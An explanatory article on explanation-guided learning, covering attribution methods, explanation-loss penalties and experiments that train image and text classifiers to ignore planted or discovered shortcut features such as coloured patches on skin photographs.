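# Training models with attribution maps, and what happens when the guide is unreliable

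## How a model's explanation becomes part of its training loss

Explanation-guided learning is a group of methods for training machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, to base their predictions on the parts of an input that ought to matter. In ordinary supervised training, a developer supplies example inputs with their correct answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Explanation-guided learning usually adds a term to that loss. This term compares an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output, with a guide map, which marks the parts that should or should not contribute.

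Researchers usually include explanations in the loss to keep a model from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which much later work builds on, opens with a model meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to treat first. The model learned from past records that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthmatic patients did do better in those records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well (Ross, 2018, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*). But asthma itself makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a hospital that followed the model would have given these patients low priority.

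Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the error, because the pattern holds there. Nothing in the inputs and labels shows that the model should not use this pattern. Someone has to supply that information, and one way is to add a term to the loss.

### Three attribution maps

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. Write f(x) for the model's score for one class and xᵢ for one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. The map is

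Gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score would change if that one value changed slightly and the rest stayed put. In a linear model the gradient is just the list of coefficients, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat it as a deep network's nearest equivalent to them.

They also give a tiny case in which it fails. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although x is the only input and has moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline input x′ (a black image, for instance) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

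IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the tiny example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input instead of one, and somebody has to choose the baseline.

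An attribution depends on the method chosen as well as on the model. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while a method from the economics of cost sharing splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain reasonable axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives different sets of axioms under which uniqueness does hold.

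Most of the image work uses Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into a stack of small grids, called activation maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and keeps track of where it occurred. Grad-CAM takes the grids A₁, A₂, … from a late layer and gives each one a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of the grid. It then adds the weighted grids and discards negative values:

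αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The final ReLU keeps only evidence for the class, since negative cells probably belong to another object. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a standard image network, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Grad-CAM can't reproduce finer detail than that in a guide map.

### The explanation loss

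With an attribution map and a guide map in hand, the general objective is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × distance(attribution map, guide map)

The distance term is the explanation loss, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. When λ is 0, training is ordinary. When λ is very large, errors in predicting the labels barely matter as long as the map is right. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the objective in nearly this form, with an optional term for general properties such as sparse maps.

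Ross and colleagues used the input gradient. For each training example n and input value i, a person sets Aₙᵢ to 1 if the value should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. With pₙₖ for the predicted probability of class k, the explanation loss is

Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ )²

so the model pays for any sensitivity to the marked values. Penalties on input gradients were not new. Drucker and Le Cun had applied one to every input alike in 1992, to improve generalisation. What Ross and colleagues added was the mask, which aims the penalty at particular features.

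The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant parts of the input rather than enlarging them in relevant parts, because a confident model often has small gradients everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. Features marked as irrelevant are penalized rather than deleted because human masks may be imprecise. A soft penalty still lets the model use a marked feature if doing so improves its fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty.

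Other methods also encourage attribution across the whole relevant region. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a Grad-CAM map with a mask of that region using binary cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two are identical. This loss penalises both attribution on the background and low attribution on any part of the object. If the mask covers a whole dog, the loss penalises the model for recognising the dog by its face alone.

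### Why training needs second derivatives

The training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight. An explanation loss is therefore useful only if the attribution map changes smoothly enough with the weights to allow that calculation, and if the calculation is fast enough to repeat at every step. LIME, a popular explanation method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the responses, is poorly suited to this. Ross and colleagues timed it on a laptop at 1.54 seconds per digit image, against 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 images would take about 26 hours with LIME and under 3 seconds with gradients.

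But an input gradient is already a derivative, and the algorithm must now differentiate it again. For one input value x with mask M and one weight θ,

∂/∂θ (M × ∂f/∂x)² = 2M² × ∂f/∂x × ∂²f/∂θ∂x

The last factor is a mixed second derivative, which measures how the model's sensitivity to the input changes as the weight changes. Ordinary training runs the network forward to get a prediction and backward to get derivatives. Here, computing the loss already includes a backward run, so the algorithm has to differentiate through that run too. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the procedure as ordinary training of a network twice as deep. Etmann counts 5L − 2 main layer operations for a network of L layers in the general case, compared with 2L − 1 without the penalty. With 16 layers, the penalty raises the count from 31 to 78.

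In practice, training can slow down more than one would expect from the count. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured training speed on the 16-layer version of VGG. Adding the penalty of Ross and colleagues cut the speed from 12.1 batches per second to 2.6 and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues' alternative penalises the network's activations in the marked area. The forward pass already computes these activations, so the penalty needs no second derivative, and training ran at 11.8 batches per second.

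A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its input gradient stays constant when the input moves slightly. The gradient still changes with the weights, so the penalty gives the training algorithm something to follow. For f(x) = v × ReLU(wx) with wx positive, the gradient is vw, which depends on both weights but not on x. Etmann shows that the same holds for deep ReLU networks. The penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, though averaging over a batch of examples smooths the jumps out.

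### Where guide maps come from

People are the original source of the guide, as when a radiologist outlines a lesion or an annotator draws a box around an animal. This is slow, and Gao and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to make mistakes when marking regions than when assigning labels. A loosely drawn boundary can miss part of an object or include something irrelevant. A box is quicker to draw than an outline, but it includes some background unless the object is rectangular.

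Ready-made segmentation models, which divide any picture into regions, take almost no effort to use on each image, but they have no information about the task. Hong and colleagues show a photograph of dogs for which the segmentation mainly picks out the surroundings.

Hong and colleagues therefore train a second network alongside the classifier to produce the masks. It learns to choose a region so that the classifier is confident when given only that region and unconfident when given only the rest. Zhang and colleagues also use a second network, but they train it beforehand on a small set of images known to be free of shortcuts (as little as 1% of the training data) and mark for penalty whatever it rates as unimportant. A mask network that learns from the same contaminated data as the classifier lacks the outside knowledge about the shortcut that clean images provide, and a sufficiently reliable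 shortcut would meet its criterion very well.

The easiest guide to obtain is the image itself. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts each picture to greyscale and uses the result as the target, because contrast and brightness often follow the outlines of objects. But a greyscale target also gives a white wall a higher score than the black cat in front of it. In a few fields, the guide can come from physics. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) mentions work on finding cracks in materials that derives its target from the stress field around the crack's tip.

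### Plausible, faithful and "causal"

An attribution map can be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, or by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction and gives the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write prose explanations from ones people wrote. Those explanations will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system reached its answer.

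For guided training, plausibility in practice means overlap between the attribution map and the regions people marked. The explanation loss pushes on exactly this quantity, so a rise in it after training is close to guaranteed and proves little. Researchers usually check faithfulness by intervention. Gao and colleagues list two common scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted parts)

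sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted parts alone)

If the map is faithful, removing the highlighted parts should hurt the prediction a lot, and keeping only those parts should hurt it little. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with holes in it looks like nothing in the training data, so the model's score may fall for that reason alone. Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with plausibility. In their survey, Gao and colleagues define faithfulness as being true to the model's reasoning, but illustrate it with a diagnostic model whose explanations agree with medical knowledge, which is plausibility.

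The whole method leans on faithfulness. Ross and colleagues state the premise openly: *if* explanations describe a model's underlying behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. An input gradient does describe the model correctly, but only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. The flat function from earlier shows the gap. At x = 2 a penalty on the gradient is already zero, and the model depends on x as much as it ever did. Chen and colleagues derive a bound that makes the same point in general form. If only the background of an image changes, by an amount Δ, then

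change in prediction ≤ g × Δ + (κ/2) × Δ²

where g is the size of the gradient on the background and κ limits how quickly that gradient can itself change. Pushing g to zero at the training images is some protection against a new background. It is full protection only if κ is small too, and in a ReLU network the gradient can jump, so strictly speaking no finite κ exists. How often maps and behaviour come apart in trained networks is an empirical matter, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that they can diverge substantially.

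In this literature, a causal feature is one that determines the label and keeps doing so when the surroundings change. Chen and colleagues assume in their theory that every input divides cleanly into an object part and a background part, and that the label depends only on the object part. Whoever draws a mask is likewise stating a belief about which features are causal, and training on the mask does not test that belief. The training data cannot settle it either because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a shortcut by definition helps predict the label in that data.

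A plain mask cannot correct the pneumonia model's error of treating asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma raises risk, so a doctor asked to mark the relevant features would surely include it, and the mask would then leave the error untouched. Marking asthma as irrelevant would remove the error, but also the real danger signal. The doctor wants asthma to count in the other direction, but a plain mask can only mark it as relevant or irrelevant. Ross and colleagues list signed guidance of this kind among possible extensions.

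### A worked example with two features

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the penalty can help and how it can do harm. Let the label y be a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature is x₁ = y + e₁, where the noise e₁ has variance 1. The shortcut is x₂ = y + e₂, where e₂ has variance 0.25, and the two noises are independent of each other and of y. The shortcut is the better predictor in the training data because it is less noisy. The two features have the same form, and x₁ is "core" only because it will keep tracking y in future data, while x₂ will not.

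The model is linear, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with squared error as its prediction loss. Its input gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input, so the attribution map is perfectly faithful and the complications above do not arise. A penalty on squared gradients becomes a penalty on squared weights, which is ridge regression. Ross makes the same comparison for deep networks, where a uniform gradient penalty resembles ridge regression on the model's local linear approximation. A mask makes the ridge penalty selective, so the two features have separate penalties, λ₁ and λ₂.

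The prediction error is y − f = (1 − w₁ − w₂)y − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂. Squaring, averaging and adding the penalties gives the total loss:

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + 0.25w₂² + λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations,

(2 + λ₁)w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + (1.25 + λ₂)w₂ = 1

whose solution is

w₁ = (0.25 + λ₂)/D and w₂ = (1 + λ₁)/D, with D = (2 + λ₁)(1.25 + λ₂) − 1

Without guidance, both penalties are zero and D = 1.5, so w₁ = 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 and w₂ = 1/1.5 = 0.67. The model puts four times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature, which is the right choice for the training data.

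Now let the data change. The shortcut keeps its variance of 1.25 but becomes independent of y and of x₁. The expected squared error is then

(1 − w₁)² + w₁² + 1.25w₂²

For the unguided weights, that comes to 0.69 + 0.03 + 0.56 = 1.28. Because of the shortcut, this model does worse than one that always predicts zero, which would score 1.00.

Suppose a developer correctly marks x₂ as irrelevant and sets λ₂ = 10. Then D = 2 × 11.25 − 1 = 21.5, which gives w₁ = 10.25/21.5 = 0.48 and w₂ = 1/21.5 = 0.05. The error after the change is 0.27 + 0.23 + 0.003 = 0.50, almost exactly that of the best model using x₁ alone.

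Suppose instead that the developer marks x₁ by mistake, with λ₁ = 10. Then D = 12 × 1.25 − 1 = 14, w₁ = 0.25/14 = 0.02 and w₂ = 11/14 = 0.79. The penalty makes the model rely even more on the shortcut, and the error after the change is 0.96 + 0.0003 + 0.77 = 1.74, much higher than with no guide.

| Guide | w₁ | w₂ | Error on training-type data | Error after x₂ stops tracking y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
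| None | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Penalise x₂, λ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Penalise x₂, λ = 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Penalise x₁, λ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 1.74 |

Developers normally see only the column for training-type data, which is misleading. The correct guide at full strength raises the error there from 0.17 to 0.46, while the mistaken guide raises it only to 0.19. A developer who used held-out data from the original source to choose between the two guides would pick the mistaken one, and using the same data to tune λ would lead them to set it to zero.

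Ross and colleagues encountered the tuning problem with real networks. They advise against choosing λ by validation accuracy when the validation data share the shortcut, and suggest raising it until the prediction loss and the explanation loss are of similar size. This sets a reasonable penalty strength but doesn't test whether the mask is on the right feature. Even the good result of 0.50 holds only while x₁ tracks y, because the penalty has left the model with almost nothing else to use.

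## Penalising known decoys in digits and skin photographs

In the two-feature example, the developer knew which input was the shortcut. Researchers also knew the shortcut in most of the early experiments. They planted a decoy, or chose one they had already noticed, then marked it and checked whether the penalty stopped the network from using it.

### Planted decoys

Ross and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, on a loss with three terms:

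loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × explanation loss + λ₂ × Σⱼ θⱼ²

The explanation loss is their masked gradient penalty. The last term keeps the network's weights θⱼ small, a standard way to reduce overfitting. In most experiments λ₁ was 1000, which made the first two terms similar in size, and λ₂ was 0.0001.

The penalty shrinks gradients on the decoy but does not constrain those on relevant inputs, because confident predictions often have small gradients everywhere. For example, if a network has learned to recognise a clearly written 7, its output should barely change when one of the strokes changes slightly.

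The first dataset, Toy Color, tests whether a mask can make a network change its rule. Each image has 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours and belongs to one of two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule classifies every image correctly, so you can't tell from accuracy which one a network has learned. Without a mask, the networks consistently learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks switched to the top-row rule. The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules.

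Switching required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of the marked images. This is probably because, with 50 marked images among some 20,000, about half of all randomly drawn batches of 256 would contain none, so the penalty would have no effect in those steps.

Masks also changed how much data the network needed. It reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images when everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking the corners themselves as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. That mask left the network with the top-row rule, which Ross and colleagues suggest is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

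Their second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 rows pairs four measurements of an iris flower with thirty measurements of a breast tumour, and the flower's species always corresponds to the tumour type. An ordinary network reached 92% accuracy on held-out rows, averaged over 350 random splits. When the flower measurements were removed from the test rows, its accuracy fell to 81%. A network trained with a penalty on the four flower columns had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

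Decoy MNIST is the dataset later researchers reused most. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which this network gets 96% of test images right. Ross and colleagues added a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. The decoy raised training accuracy from 98% to 99.6% and cut test accuracy to 55%. When the mask covered the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained on clean digits.

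The mask in this experiment is perfect, because the program that drew the squares also recorded where they were. The squares never touch the digit, and the digit alone is enough to give the right answer. The result shows that the penalty can remove a decoy when conditions are about as favourable as they could be.

### Finding another explanation without a guide

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs to mark. For these cases Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call find-another-explanation, in which each network's own gradients become the mask for the next:

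1. Train a network with no mask.
2. For each training example, mark every input whose gradient is at least some fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add that network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

The result is a series of networks that get similar accuracy from different inputs. A person who knows the field then looks at the attribution maps and picks one.

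On Toy Color, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had no rule left to use, so its maps were noisy and its accuracy was low. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of clean training, but by the last repetition some maps highlighted the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. The results were less clear on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the most important words changed from one network to the next and mostly stayed intuitive, but test accuracy was unstable.

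The procedure works on these datasets because the first network learns the decoy. In the two-feature model, the unguided weights were 0.17 on the core feature and 0.67 on the shortcut. The core gradient is a quarter of the shortcut's, so a cut-off of 0.67 marks only the shortcut, and the second model is the well-guided one. If the core feature had been less noisy than the shortcut, the first mask would have marked the core feature, and the second model would have relied on the shortcut. The procedure therefore produces alternative models but can't rank them, and held-out data from the original source would again favour the shortcut.

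### How contextual decomposition scores a group of pixels

A gradient describes one pixel at a time, but a plaster or a ruler is a pattern of many pixels. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) instead scores a whole group of pixels. The score comes from contextual decomposition, a method first designed for networks that read text. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to image networks.

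The method runs the image through the network once and, at every layer, splits each unit's value into a sum, β + γ. The β term is the part that comes from the chosen group of pixels, and γ is the rest.

At the input, β is the image with everything outside the group set to zero, and γ is the image with the group set to zero. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, called the bias. The multiplication can treat the two accounts separately. The bias comes from neither, so the method divides it in proportion to their sizes:

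β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

At a ReLU, the group gets what it would have produced alone, and the other account gets whatever is needed to make the total right:

β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The method selects the position with the largest β + γ and passes on both its β and its γ. At the end of the network, β for a class is the group's score, and β + γ equals the network's output for that class before conversion into a probability.

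Suppose a unit receives 3 from a coloured plaster and −5 from the skin around it, and has a bias of 0.8. The plaster gets 3/8 of the bias, so its contribution β is 3.3 and the skin's contribution γ is −4.5. The total is −1.2, which the ReLU sets to 0. After the ReLU, β is still 3.3, and γ is −3.3. The input gradient through this unit is zero because a slight change in the plaster would leave the unit off, so a penalty on the gradient misses the unit's dependence on the plaster. Contextual decomposition captures this dependence in the positive β, since the plaster would have switched the unit on without the skin's negative contribution, and might do so with a different patch of skin.

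These rules are partly a matter of convention, and a different rule would give the plaster a different score. Singh and colleagues first treated the bias and the ReLU in another way, but changed this after finding that it did poorly on deep image networks.

The training method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), adds the scores to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ | β(group) − target |

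For a decoy, the target is zero. Computing β takes a forward pass and no input gradient, so training needs no second derivatives. When a developer trains only the last layers, the method also skips the frozen early layers when it computes updates. Without freezing, the savings can disappear. On Decoy MNIST, Rieger and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per epoch for CDEP, 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for ordinary training, and CDEP also used the most memory.

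### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The main test of CDEP uses photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images with a confirmed diagnosis, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, show a brightly coloured patch, such as a plaster, next to the lesion. An ordinary network learns to associate the patch with benign lesions, which could be dangerous for a patient with a plaster next to a melanoma.

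To make the masks automatically, Rieger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to divide each image into segments of similar colour, then a rule to pick out segments whose average colour was far from a typical light skin tone. They set the target for those segments to zero. The classifier was a 16-layer VGG network pretrained on everyday photographs, and only its last layers were trained on the skin images.

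The rule for drawing masks depends on the skin tone of the people in the photographs. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), which uses the 2019 edition of the ISIC images, notes that they show only Europeans with lighter skin. The rule could mark the skin itself as the decoy if it were applied to darker skin.

The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of malignant predictions that are correct.

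| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP scores best in every column, but by a small margin. On images without patches, its AUC is 0.02 higher than that of ordinary training and 0.01 higher than that of a network trained without the patched images. These differences are larger than the spread between runs, which was below 0.006 for AUC. Still, leaving out the patched images, which make up half of the benign ones, gives much of the benefit without an explanation loss.

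The test sets also lack the most important case, a cancer with a patch beside it, because no malignant image in the collection has a patch. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the networks would miss such a cancer. Including patched images raises AUC from 0.87 to 0.93 for the ordinary network and from 0.88 to 0.93 for the network that never saw a patch in training. Since the two rises are almost equal, a learned link between patches and benign lesions can't explain most of the ordinary network's improvement.

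The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients hinders learning when the decoy is a complex feature. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven. Because of memory limits, they trained the gradient-penalty network in batches of 16 images with a very low learning rate, and could not search widely over settings. The result is weak evidence against gradient penalties on skin photographs in general.

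On Decoy MNIST, where memory was no obstacle, the gradient penalty worked at least as well as CDEP. Rieger and colleagues' convolutional network classified 60.1% of test images correctly with ordinary training, 97.2% with CDEP and 99.0% with the gradient penalty.

ColorMNIST, a different set of digits, separates the two methods better. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test images. An ordinary network scores 0.2%, far worse than guessing, because it relies on colour. No mask can help, since the colour is on the digit itself. Rieger and colleagues instead set the target to zero for randomly sampled single pixels. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so the network can still use groups of pixels to recognise the digit. CDEP reached 31.0%, while the gradient penalty stayed at 0.2%. CDEP has an advantage here because it can measure the importance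 of a group of pixels separately from that of each pixel in it, although 31% is still a poor score for recognising digits.

CDEP also worked on planted words in film reviews. Rieger and colleagues inserted "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. An ordinary network then classified 56.6% of unaltered test reviews correctly, while a network penalised for relying on the planted words classified 75.4% correctly.

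### Sugar beet leaves on agar

The skin patches came from a real dataset, but the researchers knew about them before they trained the model. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe a case where the decoy was discovered only after training. In their approach, called explanatory interactive learning, an expert sees the model's prediction for an example together with an attribution map. If the prediction is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks the error, and the model trains on the correction.

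The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from those infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. Plant scientists cut small discs from the leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them over five days. The 2,410 images came as ordinary colour images and as hyperspectral ones, which record many wavelengths from 380 to 1010 nanometres. Only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots.

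A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%), which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones.

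After looking at the predictions and maps, the plant scientists decided that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues applied this one rule to every image, so the correction was less interactive than the name suggests. They made a mask for each image covering everything outside the leaf, then retrained the model from scratch. They used the loss of Ross and colleagues, but penalised the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM takes its map, instead of at the pixels.

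Afterwards, the maps highlighted the leaves and often the spots themselves. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%. The researchers had no images without the agar problem, so they made some by replacing the background of every test image with a uniform value.

| Test images (hyperspectral) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
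| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

This tests the network's behaviour as well as its maps, which matters because Schramowski and colleagues chose λ by looking at the maps. The correction clearly made the network less dependent on the agar. In the last row, the original network did no better than guessing. But the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so either some of the dependence remained or the artificial images themselves lowered its accuracy. The original network's 81% in the middle row suggests that it had also learned something from the leaves, since a uniform background carries no information about infection.

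The correction failed on the ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1000 and found none that gave acceptable maps in every run. They attribute this to differences in how the leaves look across wavelengths. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which a colour image doesn't contain. A penalty can stop a network from relying on a decoy only if the remaining inputs contain information it can use instead. The digits in Decoy MNIST and the tumour measurements in Iris-Cancer provided that information, but the visible colours of an early infection may not.

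Schramowski and colleagues also tried a correction that requires no attribution map during training. They copied each training image, replaced the marked pixels with random values, kept the label, and added the copies to the training data. On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, the ordinary network scored 48% on the test images. One copy per image raised this to 82% and three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. So when the position of a decoy is known, randomising its pixels can work as well as penalising the network for using them. However, the copies make the training set several times larger, and someone has to choose realistic replacement values.

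Schramowski and colleagues applied the gradient penalty, this time at the pixels, to PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Many of its horse pictures carry a photographer's tag in the corner, and an ordinary network used the tag to recognise horses. After correction, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The horse pictures in the test set have tags too, so some drop is to be expected when a network stops using them.

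### Penalties on internal directions

Some artefacts in medical images have no outline. A scanner can make every image slightly brighter, for example. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore describe the decoy inside the network. They take the activations a(x) at a late layer, which form a long list of numbers for each image, and look for a direction h in which those numbers move when the decoy is present. This is called a concept activation vector. The explanation loss is then

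( ∇ₐf · h )²

which measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The guide consists of a yes or no for each image in a sample, depending on whether it contains the decoy, and no one has to draw a region.

The guide's quality now depends on how accurately h captures the decoy. The usual way to find h is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the decoy from images without it, and use its weights. These weights can point in the wrong direction even when the classifier separates the images very well. Suppose one unit responds to the decoy plus some noise, and a second unit contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding the decoy to an image changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0). Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between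 each unit's activation and the yes-or-no label, which gives (1, 0) in this example. They tested both methods by inserting decoys into images and measuring how the activations of a VGG network changed. The covariance directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' directions. Using the covariance directions also produced better corrected networks.

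In the skin photographs, the decoy was a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some images from one class. The change is hardly visible, but it covers the whole image, so the mask for the pixel penalty had to as well. Accuracy was measured on clean test images and on test images that all contained the message.

| Network | Ordinary training: clean / with decoy | Pixel-gradient penalty | Direction penalty |
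|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 78.7% / 61.1% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 83.1% / 68.7% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

The direction penalty recovered far more of the lost accuracy, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 6 points. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss, because the decoy's direction can overlap with directions for useful features. On artificially brightened hand X-rays, the VGG network scored 49.8%. The pixel penalty left that figure unchanged, while the direction penalty raised it to 77.7%. On portraits, the decoy was a shirt collar that the network used to judge hair colour. A collar occupies a specific area of the picture that a mask can cover, and the pixel penalty raised accuracy from 82.8% to 91.2%, close to the 92.6% reached with the direction penalty.

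Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the pixel mask but deal with the fact that an input gradient describes the model only close to one image. They penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a small distance of the image, when only the marked pixels may change:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is the change. Ghitu and colleagues show that keeping this maximum small limits how far the output can move when the marked pixels change within that distance. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they try random changes, search for changes that give a high value, or compute an upper limit. Across their datasets, which include Decoy MNIST and skin photographs, they report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods.

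### Noticing and marking the decoy

All of these methods need someone to identify the decoy first, so the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats detection as the first step and mitigation as the second. The skin photographs contained a decoy that people missed. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, and in a rough count Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the one trained to ignore coloured patches had learned to use the rulers. The penalty did not prevent this because nobody had marked them.

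Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, look for such decoys by grouping images according to how the network processes them. On melanoma images, grouping the pixel-level attribution maps picked out the dark circle that some microscopes leave around the lesion, because the circle appears in the same place each time. Rulers, which can lie anywhere, formed a group only when Pahde and colleagues compared attributions inside the network. Other groups showed hair or a bluish tint. Experts still have to judge what each group means, since an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease.

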